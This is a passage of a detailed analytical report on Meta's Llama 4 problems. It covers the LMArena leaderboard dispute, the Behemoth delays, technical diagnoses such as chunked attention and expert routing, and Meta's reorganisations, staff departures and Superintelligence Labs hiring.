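The benefit therefore depends heavily on σ, and Singh and colleagues gave figures that imply inconsistent values for it. In one place they wrote that a simulation with 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points, which implies a σ of 65. Elsewhere they put the gain at about 50 points for 20 versions, which implies a σ of 27.

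"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test of submitting multiple versions to the real Chatbot Arena. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, where several of them worked. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

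LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed nearly all of this, though not the count of Meta's versions. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink as people voted on the published model. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. The margins for the two versions that differed overlapped too, so neither experiment shows much. LMArena added that a policy it had published in March 2024 allowed any company to test private versions, and that it had tested nine for Cohere.

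LMArena is probably right that luck alone adds little. By the same formula, a gain of 11 points from 50 tests implies a spread of about 5 points, so Meta's 27 versions would have gained only about 10 points by chance. But the versions may have differed in ways that mattered to voters, in which case testing many of them would also have helped Meta find the style people liked best. LMArena counts this as genuine improvement. It may be, if people want that style from an assistant, but the same changes wouldn't necessarily make a model better at law or programming.

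LMArena also wrote in its defence that it had always published results only for publicly available models, but it had ranked the experimental Maverick second, and nobody could download that version. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first replies did not address companies' ability to hide their worse scores. LMArena later said that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

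Private testing can also help a company by giving it the questions that people ask its models. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and found that including many LMArena conversations raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions with answers judged by a language model, so the result is weak evidence about LMArena's own rankings. Nobody has shown that Meta trained Llama 4 on LMArena conversations.

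LeCun made the most damaging comment about the results in Heikkilä's interview *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, published by the Financial Times in January 2026 as he was leaving Meta. He said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His comment carries some weight because he had been Meta's chief AI scientist, but he didn't run the Llama 4 project and had fallen out with the company over its direction. He may have been referring only to the LMArena version, whose use was already publicly known. He gave no examples of Meta switching models on other benchmarks.

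### Behemoth's delays

Meta planned to release Behemoth in April 2025, in time for its first AI conference for developers. It then moved the date to June, and in mid-May the Wall Street Journal reported another delay, to the autumn or later. The article, Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025), cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly and that some staff doubted it was enough of an advance to justify a release. Meta's shares fell by 2% on the day of the report.

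Meta had made the delay more awkward by publishing Behemoth's results in April, while it was still training the model. SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025) recounted that people inside the company now worried it would not live up to those claims. Behemoth could disappoint them despite strong scores on a few science and mathematics benchmarks, because a model can do well on those tests without being much better at the things customers would use it for. With 288 billion active parameters, Behemoth would have to be much better at those things to be worth the cost of running it.

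### A diagnosis from SemiAnalysis

*Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), an article by the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis, gives the most detailed explanation of Behemoth's failure. It blames how the model read long texts, how it assigned tokens to experts, the quality of its data and how Meta ran its experiments. The article introduces this list with "we believe" and names no source inside Meta for any of the four points. Outsiders can check part of the first point, because Meta published the code for Scout and Maverick, but they have to trust SemiAnalysis on the rest.

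The first problem concerns attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Ordinary attention compares every token with all the tokens before it. A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, so doubling its length quadruples the work. Long documents therefore take a great deal of computation.

Chunked attention reduces computation by splitting the text into fixed-length blocks and letting each token attend only as far back as the start of its block. A text of n tokens split into blocks of c tokens needs about nc/2 comparisons, so the number grows in proportion to the text's length. Scout and Maverick use blocks of 8,192 tokens in three of every four layers. For a text of 262,144 tokens, this cuts the comparisons in each of those layers from about 34 billion to 1.1 billion.

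The disadvantage appears at the boundary between blocks. Suppose a model working on a long problem finds at token 8,190 that x equals 7, and a new block starts three tokens later. In the chunked layers, the first token of the new block can't attend to anything before it, including the value of x. Adding more chunked layers doesn't help, because they all have the same boundaries. The model can retrieve the value only through the remaining layers, where tokens can attend to all the earlier text. Patel and colleagues think these layers in Behemoth were not enough to make up for the loss.

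Some other models use a sliding window instead. Each token can attend to a fixed number of tokens immediately before it, so there are no abrupt boundaries. Over several layers, information can also reach a token from outside its window, because the tokens within the window already contain information from tokens before them.

This flaw would be especially harmful in a reasoning model, which can generate many thousands of tokens as it reasons. Patel and colleagues believe that Meta didn't notice in time because it lacked proper tests of long-context performance. The poor results on Fiction.liveBench are consistent with that. But chunked attention is unlikely to explain Maverick's failures on Aider Polyglot, where most exercises are short enough to fit in one block.

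The second problem is how Behemoth chose its experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router gives every token a score for every expert. Most models use token-choice routing, in which the router sends each token to the K experts with the highest scores. Every token goes to the same number of experts, but some experts may receive many tokens while others receive few and learn little, leaving the processors that hold them partly idle. Developers usually correct this by adjusting the training to spread tokens more evenly.

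Google's researchers introduced the opposite method, expert-choice routing, in 2022. The router goes through the experts one at a time and picks the N tokens with the highest scores for each. With T tokens and E experts, N is:

N = K × T / E

Suppose a training step contains 128,000 tokens, the model has 16 experts, and K is 1. Each expert then processes exactly 8,000 tokens, and all the processors stay equally busy. However, several experts may select one token while none selects another.

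The method is poorly suited to generating text because a model writes one token at a time. If 16 people are using the model, there are 16 new tokens to share among 16 experts, and each expert can take only one. Whether a token gets a suitable expert may depend on what other users are asking. With a single user, the formula gives each expert a sixteenth of a token. During training, the router can also compare a token with later ones in the same passage, which don't exist yet when the model is writing.

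For these reasons, developers who start with expert choice usually finish with token choice. Patel and colleagues report that Meta made this switch partway through the Behemoth run. They consider the switch normal, but report that performance dropped and the model ended up meaningfully worse than it would have been if Meta had used token choice throughout. Meta's description of Maverick, in which each token goes to one of 128 experts, matches token choice, but it doesn't show whether Behemoth started differently.

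According to SemiAnalysis, Meta also switched during the run from public collections of web pages to pages it had gathered with its own software. This should have given it better data, but the team had never cleaned such a collection at this scale and had trouble removing duplicates. Training a model on the same passages too often wastes computation and may cause it to memorise them. SemiAnalysis thought Behemoth needed three to four times as much text as Llama 3.1, although Meta's own figure was only a little more than double. Patel and colleagues add that Meta, unlike other leading laboratories, did not use transcripts of YouTube videos.

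The last complaint is that Meta put untested ideas into its largest model. Researchers normally test an idea with an ablation, training two small models that differ in one respect and comparing them. If the idea helps, they try it on progressively larger models, because some improvements disappear with size. SemiAnalysis says that the Llama 4 team skipped proper ablations for some parts of the design, and that nobody in charge settled which of several competing research directions to follow. Meta did do some of this work. It reported a technique called MetaP for choosing training settings on one model and transferring them to models of other sizes, but good settings can't make up for failing to compare a design with the alternatives.

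### The shock from DeepSeek

While Meta was preparing Llama 4, DeepSeek published two open-weight models, V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. DeepSeek said R1 performed as well as ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost. Mathew Oldham, an infrastructure director at Meta, told colleagues that DeepSeek's latest model might outperform the next Llama, according to two employees cited by The Information (summarised in Fortune, 2025).

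Meta set up four "war rooms" in response. According to The Decoder, two studied how DeepSeek had made its models so cheap to train and run, a third investigated DeepSeek's training data, and the fourth considered how to restructure Meta's own models. A Meta spokesperson said the company regularly evaluated competitors' models and looked forward to extending its leadership with Llama 4, according to Neowin's *Meta creates four 'war rooms' to unravel how DeepSeek is outperforming rivals*.

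Siegler quotes a CNBC report that traces Llama 4's struggles to the panic over DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek certainly raised the standard Meta had to meet and displaced it as the leading maker of open-weight models, but it is less clear that DeepSeek made Llama 4 any worse. According to The Decoder, an anonymous post on a forum for technology workers had claimed, before R1 caused any panic, that DeepSeek's V3 was already beating the unreleased Llama 4 on benchmarks. The post alone is weak evidence, but Epoch later gave Llama 4 Maverick and V3 the same score. If the post was right, DeepSeek exposed a problem Meta already had. Meta's war rooms may still have contributed to late changes or a hurried release, though nobody has shown which changes, if any, came from them.

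### Which failures could Meta have avoided?

Some of Meta's difficulties were ordinary research risks. Other laboratories were using mixtures of experts successfully, so Meta had good reason to switch, but a first attempt was likely to bring problems. Even experienced teams run into surprises in large training runs. SemiAnalysis gives the example of GPT-4.5. OpenAI tested its experiments for that model on internal code that it believed the model had never seen. The model seemed to be generalising well, until OpenAI discovered during the run that employees had copied some of the code from public sources and the model had memorised it.

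However, Meta took on many of these risks at once. Llama 4 was the first Llama family to use a mixture of experts, to train on images and text together, and to use chunked attention. If SemiAnalysis is right, Meta also changed the routing and the data in the middle of its most expensive run, which would have made it hard to tell what was causing a problem. A year earlier, the Llama 3 team had chosen a simple design after small experiments, and its largest run had gone smoothly.

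LeCun's explanation is nearly the opposite. He told Heikkilä that the GenAI group ignored new ideas from his researchers and chose things that were "essentially safe and proved". Both accounts could be partly true, since most of Llama 4's methods had already appeared elsewhere but were new to the people using them at Meta. But LeCun was complaining that Meta had ignored his own laboratory's work. More new ideas would also hardly have helped a team that was struggling to test the ones it had.

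The lack of a long-context test is harder to excuse than any of the design choices. A 36-question benchmark showed within days that Scout could not follow a long story, and Meta could have written a similar test before advertising a 10-million-token context window. Meta also had time to respond to o1. DeepSeek, a much younger company, released R1 four months after o1-preview, while Meta had not released a reasoning model after almost seven months.

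The LMArena episode had nothing to do with research risk. Meta could have submitted the downloadable version of Maverick to LMArena before the launch. The rating would have been less impressive, but it would have been for the model that people received.

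## How did Meta's organisation and management affect its models?

Meta's organisation probably contributed to the failure of Llama 4, mainly because the people exploring new methods and the people building the next Llama worked in separate groups with different aims. But the evidence is weaker than the number of complaints suggests. Former employees describe changing priorities, a steady loss of colleagues and feuds over computing power, though most of these problems date from 2023, before Meta built Llama 3.1, which came close to the best models of its time.

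### Four reorganisations in 28 months

When ChatGPT came out, FAIR belonged to the research arm of Reality Labs, where Meta had put it in 2022. In late January 2023, Zuckerberg told his executives that he would reorganise parts of the company and change its priorities, according to The New York Times (2023). He also wanted to release something quickly. FAIR's researchers in Paris had a model called Genesis ready, and Meta renamed it LLaMA.

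A month later he announced the GenAI group. Meta reorganised its AI teams three more times by the end of June 2025.

| Date | Change | Who led | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Meta gathers its generative AI work into one product group, GenAI | Ahmad Al-Dahle, under chief product officer Chris Cox | To "turbocharge" the work and get models into products faster |
| January 2024 | FAIR moves from Reality Labs to Cox's product organisation, beside GenAI | Joelle Pineau (FAIR) and Al-Dahle (GenAI), both under Cox | A more coherent research plan |
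| May 2025 | Meta splits its generative AI staff into AI Products and AGI Foundations | Connor Hayes (products); Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel (foundations) | Faster development and clearer ownership |
| June 2025 | All AI teams, including FAIR, join Meta Superintelligence Labs | Alexandr Wang | To build "personal superintelligence for everyone" |

GenAI was a product group from the start. Zuckerberg said in the announcement that it would first build "creative and expressive tools" and later AI personas, and he mentioned chat in WhatsApp and filters for Instagram (quoted in Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products*, 2023). More than 2,000 employees applied to join, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta reportedly shifting resources from AI research to generative AI for products*.

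The move in January 2024 was smaller than some later accounts suggest. Zuckerberg told Heath, in *Inside Meta's big AI reorg*, that he was placing two research labs next to each other, whereas an April 2025 Fortune article by Sharon Goldman describes the move as combining FAIR and GenAI into a single group. Zuckerberg said the idea came from Andrew Bosworth, the technology chief who was giving FAIR up, and that he didn't expect it to feel very different. Cox was more ambitious in his note to staff, which made Llama "the primary launch vehicle for progress towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person). FAIR's research would now matter to the company mostly if it improved Llama, which another group was building.

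By May 2025, Meta thought that its one large generative AI organisation was too slow, so it split it into two teams. One took the Meta AI assistant. The other, AGI Foundations, took the Llama models and also worked on reasoning and voice. FAIR remained separate, apart from a multimedia team that moved to AGI Foundations. Meta had brought its people together in 2023, also to move faster. Both decisions could have been right, since the division had grown to nearly 2,000 people. But the new structure lasted only about five weeks before Meta Superintelligence Labs replaced it.

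### Disputes over computing power

The first serious dispute was inside FAIR, between the mostly American team behind OPT-175B and the Paris team behind LLaMA, according to a September 2023 report in The Information that McKay summarises in *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*. The Paris researchers believed that a smaller model could compete with much larger ones, and felt that they were getting too little computing power to prove it. The dispute reached senior managers, who did not resolve it. Antoine Bordes, who ran FAIR's Paris office, resigned a week before LLaMA's release, exhausted from working Californian hours. Meta then abandoned the OPT line and put members of both teams to work on Llama 2.

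Duplicated work probably set Meta back more than dividing the chips did. Each team needs its own engineers to clean data, repair runs and test designs, and the company eventually drops one of the models. By the Chinchilla rule, a model's parameters and training tokens should grow together, so if two teams split a computing budget equally, each can use about √½, or 71%, of the parameters and tokens that one team could have used with the whole budget. That makes each model only somewhat weaker.

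The rivalry also benefited Meta. If the company had given all its computing power to the OPT team in 2022, it might never have developed LLaMA, which succeeded because of a different idea about how large a model should be.

Pineau, who was running FAIR at the time, admitted to The Information that there was "some tension" over computing, and said that leaders from different parts of the business decided the allocations about once a month. Her account is good evidence because she had no reason to exaggerate FAIR's problems. Monthly decisions are awkward for a training run that lasts two months. Managers are unlikely to stop their most important run halfway, but they can much more easily cut the smaller experiments that prepare for the next model.

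After 2023, FAIR and GenAI competed for computing power. The Journal reported that Meta was moving hardware from research to the new product group. Two years later, former employees told Goldman (2025), in *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say*, that FAIR had access to less computing power than the generative AI teams. Meta told her it does not comment on how it allocates computing. According to The Star's *Meta Platforms' AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher* (2025), Tian Yuandong, a former research director at FAIR, also said that limited computing had caused internal conflicts as language models became the industry's main focus.

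These accounts agree that Meta was short of chips, but they don't show that it divided them badly. A company trying to catch up in language models should give most of its computing to its main language model. FAIR's smaller share would have hurt Llama only if FAIR was doing work that Llama needed.

### Research that did not reach Llama

Bosworth thinks Meta had stopped doing exploratory research. He told Kantrowitz that a healthy laboratory builds a base model while some people improve that model step by step and others look for entirely new approaches. For Llama 3, he said, Meta used every idea it had and "unwittingly killed the pipeline". The Llama 4 team therefore started without the exploratory research that other laboratories had continued, and Meta was behind on reasoning and mixtures of experts.

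Bosworth's account explains how a successful model could lead directly to a bad one. It fits the technical record, since Llama 3's dense design and simpler post-training left Meta unprepared for the next model. However, he gave it in July 2026, and it is fairly kind to the engineers because it blames the later failure on their success with Llama 3.

Meta still had an exploratory research laboratory with about 1,000 employees. LeCun complained that GenAI ignored the laboratory's ideas. He told Heikkilä that communication broke down after Zuckerberg put more pressure on GenAI to speed up development.

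At least one public example supports his complaint. In April 2024, FAIR researchers published a method of training a language model to predict several future tokens at once instead of only the next one. DeepSeek adapted the idea for its V3 model, released that December. Meta did not mention the technique when it announced Llama 4. A competitor may therefore have made better use of FAIR's research than Meta's own Llama team did.

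One example can't establish a pattern, and multi-token prediction was only one of many things that made V3 good. Product teams also have good reason to reject most research ideas, because many that help a small model do nothing for a large one. LeCun isn't an ideal judge of what GenAI should have used. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said he'd had almost nothing to do with the language models since the first LLaMA.

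Some insiders had earlier blamed LeCun himself. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees, and some said language-model researchers had struggled to get processors and engineers because he was unenthusiastic about the technology. The available computing often went to individual researchers' pet projects, according to *Where Is Meta’s Generative Play?*, a summary of the report. LeCun's complaint that researchers got too little attention concerns a later period, so both accounts could be right. Meta may have overcorrected after giving researchers too much freedom.

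### Deadlines and unclear ownership

A deadline can damage a model if the team has to start the main training run before finishing the small experiments, because most design choices are very hard to reverse once the run has started. SemiAnalysis says the Llama 4 team skipped some of those experiments, but it doesn't say a deadline was the reason.

Meta released Scout and Maverick on a Saturday, which struck many researchers as hurried. But the company had already delayed Llama 4 several times, and it never released Behemoth, so its managers were willing to miss a date. Pressure in the final weeks is more likely to have affected the launch than the models. With another month, Meta could have helped hosting companies set up the models and obtained an LMArena rating for the version of Maverick it released, but changing how the models' attention worked would have required training them again.

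The evidence of unclear ownership is better, because some of it comes from management. Cox wrote in the memo announcing the May 2025 split that the new structure would "give each org more ownership while minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies" (quoted in Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*). This suggests that some dependencies between teams had been unclear. The memo is also consistent with SemiAnalysis' claim that nobody settled which research direction Llama 4 should follow.

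Outsiders disagree about which group at Meta built Llama 2. Goldman credits FAIR and says that a GenAI team led by Manohar Paluri took over afterwards. Others credit GenAI, which had existed for five months when the model came out. They probably disagree because many of the same people worked on the model while moving from one group to the other.

Joshua Saxe, who worked on the security of the Llama models, describes how ambition can cause confusion about ownership in *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)*. In his account, Zuckerberg announces the next big thing and creates new teams for it. Employees rush to join, whether or not they believe in the idea, because new projects offer the best chance of promotion. Each then tries to get the most impressive piece. Saxe says this happened with virtual reality and again with AI, where many of the new product leaders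 had little experience with current models. He thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had a stronger common purpose, though not necessarily smarter people.

Saxe also says that Meta measured almost everything its employees did, and that people wasted effort on improving bad metrics before performance reviews. This may be relevant to the LMArena episode. A company that rewards people for measurable results should expect them to care a lot about leaderboards, though nobody has shown that anyone's bonus depended on Maverick's rating.

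Saxe's essay also describes how open this culture was. He joined the Llama effort by reading the team's internal posts and messaging its members with a proposal. He says a good idea could get someone onto one of Meta's most important AI projects within a week. This openness made it easy for useful people to join, but it may also have made it hard to keep the project small.

### Who left, and when

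In May 2025, Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent* reported that 11 of the 2023 LLaMA paper's 14 authors had left Meta. The figure is correct, but it is easy to misapply to later Llama teams. A TBPN Digest (2025) summary of Behemoth's delay, for example, said that 11 of the 14 researchers on "Meta's Llama team" had departed. The Llama 4 team did not have 14 members, and most of the 11 had left long before Meta began building Llama 4.

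The table uses the dates and employers that Business Insider took from the researchers' LinkedIn profiles.

| When they left Meta | LLaMA authors, with their employers in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| January to June 2023, before Llama 2 | Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix, Marie-Anne Lachaux and Thibaut Lavril (Mistral); Edouard Grave (Kyutai); Gautier Izacard (Microsoft); Armand Joulin (Google DeepMind) |
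| November 2023, before Llama 3 | Eric Hambro (Anthropic) |
| July and August 2024, around the release of Llama 3.1 | Aurélien Rodriguez (Cohere); Baptiste Rozière (Mistral) |
| February 2025, two months before Llama 4 | Naman Goyal (Thinking Machines Lab) |

Lample and Lacroix founded Mistral with Arthur Mensch, who came from DeepMind. Five of the 11 who left Meta ended up there, so the departures helped create one of Meta's main competitors in open-weight models. The 11 had spent more than five years at Meta on average, and several had been there since FAIR's early days. Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar remained.

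Losing such people can damage the next model because much of what they know never appears in a paper. Published results describe the design that worked, but the people who trained the model also remember which designs failed, what warning signs came before a run became unstable and why they chose settings that look arbitrary. A new team may have to relearn this, and each mistake can waste weeks of computing.

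However, the dates of these departures count against blaming them for Llama 4's problems. Eight of the LLaMA authors had gone by the end of 2023, yet the Llama 3.1 training run that followed was stable, and the team coped well with frequent hardware failures. The team had either learned what it needed before the eight left or hired people who already knew it. The Llama 3 paper lists several hundred contributors, which suggests that a large organisation can spread this knowledge more widely than a team of 14.

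The three later departures could have mattered more to Llama 4. Goyal had worked on RoBERTa, OPT-175B and LLaMA, so he had unusually long experience of training language models at Meta. But he left only two months before the release of Scout and Maverick, when Meta must already have made most of the important decisions. His absence more likely affected the attempts to rescue Behemoth.

Meta also lost people who weren't LLaMA authors. Eight of the OPT paper's 19 authors had left or been laid off by mid-2023, according to the Journal. *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025) lists later departures. Devi Parikh, a senior director of generative AI, left in 2024 and founded an AI agent company with two other Meta researchers. Damien Sereni, who led the team working on PyTorch, left in 2025. Boris Cherny, a software engineer, moved to Anthropic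 and created its programming tool, Claude Code. Meta might not have built the same product if Cherny had stayed, because Maverick was so poor at editing code.

### FAIR's "slow death"

Pineau announced her departure in early April 2025, days before the release of Llama 4. She had joined Meta in 2017 to open its Montreal laboratory and had led all of FAIR for about two years. LeCun ran FAIR temporarily, and Robert Fergus, who had helped found it before spending five years at DeepMind, took over in May. Pineau later joined Cohere, a Canadian language-model company, according to The Logic.

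Pineau ran FAIR, not the group that built Llama 4, though the timing of her exit made it look like a judgement on the model. She told Goldman that she remained enthusiastic about Meta's AI strategy and that the time was right for her personally.

Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees that week. One said FAIR had been "dying a slow death", and others from the laboratory agreed, saying Meta had steadily moved resources from open-ended research to products. A researcher who left in 2021 remembered being able to pitch a project in robotics or speech recognition to a manager and simply start work. Another, who left in 2023 to found a company, thought Zuckerberg clearly valued GenAI more than FAIR.

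LeCun replied that "this is most definitely not the death of FAIR" and called it a new beginning. He argued that because GenAI was making products, FAIR could concentrate on his long-term goal of machines that understand the physical world, reason and plan. Meta told Goldman that its commitment to FAIR was unchanged, and that FAIR and GenAI worked closely together, which helped them coordinate and make decisions faster. LeCun's later account of a communication breakdown contradicts Meta's claim that the two groups worked closely together. It is also hard to reconcile with his own optimism in April 2025, when he was still a Meta executive and had reasons to reassure his staff.

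Some former employees did not regret the change. William Falcon, who did some of his doctoral research at FAIR, called its early years a "honeymoon period" and thought a return to building products was natural. Erik Meijer, an engineering leader whose team Meta had laid off in 2022, said that companies should fund basic research at universities and that it would be "great if FAIR disappears".

The distance between FAIR and GenAI mattered more for Llama than FAIR's decline did. LeCun's plan to focus FAIR on a different kind of AI would have increased that distance. If he was right about language models, FAIR might eventually have produced something better, but in the meantime his researchers would have been less help to GenAI, which urgently needed to learn how to train reasoning models.

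### How reliable are the insiders?

The harshest account came from Tijmen Blankevoort, a research scientist who worked on the Llama models. He posted an essay on Meta's internal message board as he was leaving in July 2025, and The Information reported on it. He wrote that he had "yet to meet someone in Meta-GenAI that truly enjoys being there" and that most people did not know what their mission was, according to Investing.com's *Meta researcher criticizes company’s AI culture in scathing essay* (2025). He also described a "culture of fear" and compared the company's problems to metastatic cancer, according to NDTV's *Metastatic Cancer* (2025).

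Fear could plausibly harm a model, because frightened people may delay reporting bad results or avoid experiments that are likely to fail. But these reports of the essay give no example of fear causing a bad technical decision. Blankevoort's statement about enjoyment can't be true of everyone. Saxe, who worked on Llama during the same period, writes that he loved his time at Meta and was proud of the project, although he often daydreamed about quitting.

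People who leave a company are more likely to be unhappy with it than people who stay, and those who write essays about leaving are probably unhappier still. Goldman's seven sources were a small fraction of former employees, and reporters often find former employees through other former employees. The Journal's 2023 sample is better because it was larger and included current staff. Unnamed sources can speak more freely, but readers can't check whether they lost a dispute or now work for a competitor.

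Hindsight is an even bigger problem, because people who know that a project went badly can easily remember a normal argument over resources as the start of its failure. Blankevoort wrote after Llama 4 had disappointed, while Meta was hiring outsiders to lead the recovery. Saxe published his essay in 2026, on the day Meta laid off a tenth of its employees. LeCun and Bosworth also knew how Llama 4 had turned out.

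Accounts from before April 2025 avoid this problem, and they support several of the complaints. In 2023, reporters described the fights over computing power, the departures and the shift toward products. Meta's models still improved over the next year. The insiders were evidently describing real problems, but anyone who had used their complaints to predict Meta's performance would have been wrong about Llama 3.1.

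### Turmoil at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI stayed ahead of Meta throughout a much more dramatic crisis and the departures that followed. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024 and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, left in September. OpenAI still released GPT-4o that May and its first reasoning models that September.

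OpenAI had earlier lost important authors and still built the leading model. Several of the people who built GPT-3, including the paper's first author, Tom Brown, left in 2021 to found Anthropic, which became an even stronger competitor than Mistral. OpenAI went on to make ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's crisis in 2023 was about who should run the company and ended in less than a week. The employees who threatened to leave were trying to keep their chief executive, and nearly all returned to their projects. At Meta, each reorganisation changed who managed the research or who was responsible for turning it into a product. OpenAI was also already ahead, and a leading company can recruit replacements more easily and has more time to recover from mistakes.

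Google is a closer parallel. All eight researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 eventually left the company, though it later rehired one of them, Noam Shazeer. Its two large AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, competed for people and computing power until Google merged them into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis in April 2023. Some researchers lost the freedom to choose their own projects, much as researchers at FAIR did, but Google caught up. When Meta released Llama 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was already one of the best models in the world.

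Hassabis, a scientist, was responsible for both the research and the Gemini models. At Meta, FAIR and GenAI had separate leaders until June 2025. From January 2024, Cox was the lowest-ranking manager in charge of both, and he also ran Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

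## What did Meta change after Llama 4?

In the year after Llama 4, Zuckerberg put an outsider in charge of all Meta's AI work, hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and assigned work on the next language model to a separate group of about 100 people. Meta nearly doubled its capital spending in 2025 and stopped publishing the weights of its best model. The new organisation released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, just over a year after Scout and Maverick.

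### The Scale AI deal

In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as O'Brien reported in *Meta ramps up AI efforts* (2025). Wang had co-founded Scale in 2016. It employs contractors around the world to label the data that AI companies use to train and improve their models, and its customers included both Meta and OpenAI. The price implied a value for the whole company of:

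$14.3 billion / 0.49 ≈ $29.2 billion

That was about twice Scale's valuation a year earlier. Meta spent $15.1 billion on stakes in private companies in the second quarter, according to a summary by the software company VectorShift, and most of that must have been for Scale. Meta's capital spending that quarter was $17 billion.

Meta's shares in Scale carried no voting rights. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* compares the terms to earlier deals between Microsoft and Inflection, Amazon and Adept, and Google and Character.AI. In each case a large company hired a start-up's leaders without buying the start-up, which, as Goldman points out, makes it harder for antitrust regulators to intervene. Meta had a particular reason to be careful because a judge had yet to rule on the US government's attempt to break it up.

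Meta could have bought labelled data as an ordinary customer, and it had already invested in Scale's previous funding round. So it was probably paying mostly for Wang and the colleagues he brought with him. The stake became riskier as soon as Meta bought it, because competitors had little reason to keep sending their training data to a company Meta half owned. OpenAI soon stopped working with Scale.

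Wang was 28 and had run a data business, not a research laboratory. Zuckerberg called him "the most impressive founder of his generation" in a memo to staff, but Goldman warned in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org* (2025) that Meta's many scientists might not welcome a chief AI officer who was not a computer scientist. Zuckerberg partly addressed this concern in July by making Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, chief scientist of the new division. Russ Salakhutdinov, a former Meta vice president of AI research, later told the Financial Times that Wang "knows what he doesn't know" and listens (*Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI*, 2026, republished by Ars Technica).

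### What Meta paid for researchers

Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself, and at least one researcher thought his message was a hoax. In June 2025, Meta approached more than 45 researchers at OpenAI, and at least four accepted, according to a New York Times article that the Hawaii Tribune-Herald carried as *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*. At the end of the month, Zuckerberg named 11 new researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a memo. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the recruiting felt like someone "breaking into our home".

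The hires are much better documented than their pay. Two people told the Times that at least one formal offer was as high as $100 million. Goldman described packages of seven to nine figures, or $1 million to almost $1 billion, for dozens of researchers. Sam Altman said publicly that Meta had offered his employees signing bonuses of $100 million, but he had an interest in making the recruits look mercenary. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta, denied that he and his colleagues had received such bonuses. The offers also don't show how much Meta actually paid, because large packages in this industry consist mainly of shares that employees receive over several years, and those who leave early lose the rest.

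Meta (2026) reported that share-based pay rose from $16.7 billion in 2024 to $20.4 billion in 2025, while the number of employees rose by 6%. It also expected pay, driven by technical hires, to be the second-largest cause of higher expenses in 2026, after infrastructure. These figures confirm that the recruitment was expensive, but they are totals for about 79,000 employees and can't be used to verify reports about any one researcher's pay.

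The offers seem less strange when compared with the cost of computing. If each of the 100 or so people training Meta's language models had earned $25 million a year, which is surely too high for most of them, the total would have been $2.5 billion, or about 3.5% of Meta's capital spending in 2025. A researcher who prevents one failed run on the scale of Behemoth could be worth that salary.

High pay didn't always persuade people to join Meta or stay. Goldman quotes an investor who had heard of three candidates choosing OpenAI or Anthropic over Meta. At least two of the new recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks. The most senior early departure was Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models and left for OpenAI after seven months.

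### Meta Superintelligence Labs and TBD Lab

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in the memo of 30 June 2025. MSL included the product teams, FAIR, the teams that built Llama and a new laboratory for the next generation of models. Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the programming site GitHub, joined to lead AI products alongside Wang. In August, Meta divided MSL into four groups.

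| Group | Leader | Work |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Training the largest language models |
| FAIR | Robert Fergus | Longer-term research |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | The Meta AI assistant and other consumer uses |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | The computing systems that the other groups rely on |

TBD stood for "to be determined". The group had about 100 hand-picked researchers, who worked in a part of Meta's headquarters that required a special badge. Wang and Zuckerberg had offices there, and guards or colleagues occasionally caught other employees trying to sneak in, according to *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI*.

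This structure dealt with two complaints about the old one. Research and the main models had one leader for the first time since 2022, and his only job was AI. A group of 100 is much easier to coordinate than a division of 2,000, so it should be clearer who decides which design to use. But TBD Lab was even more cut off from the rest of Meta than the GenAI group had been from FAIR. If poor communication between researchers and model builders had hurt Llama 4, isolating the new lab was an odd way to fix it, unless the ideas Meta needed were now coming from the new hires.

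Zuckerberg also didn't put all of Meta's AI work under Wang. By April 2026, a separate unit under a manager named Saba was building what an internal memo called "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". Fortune (2026) reported that many people saw the unit as a hedge that would keep product work going while Wang pursued superintelligence. The arrangement also meant that the main models again depended on a group outside MSL.

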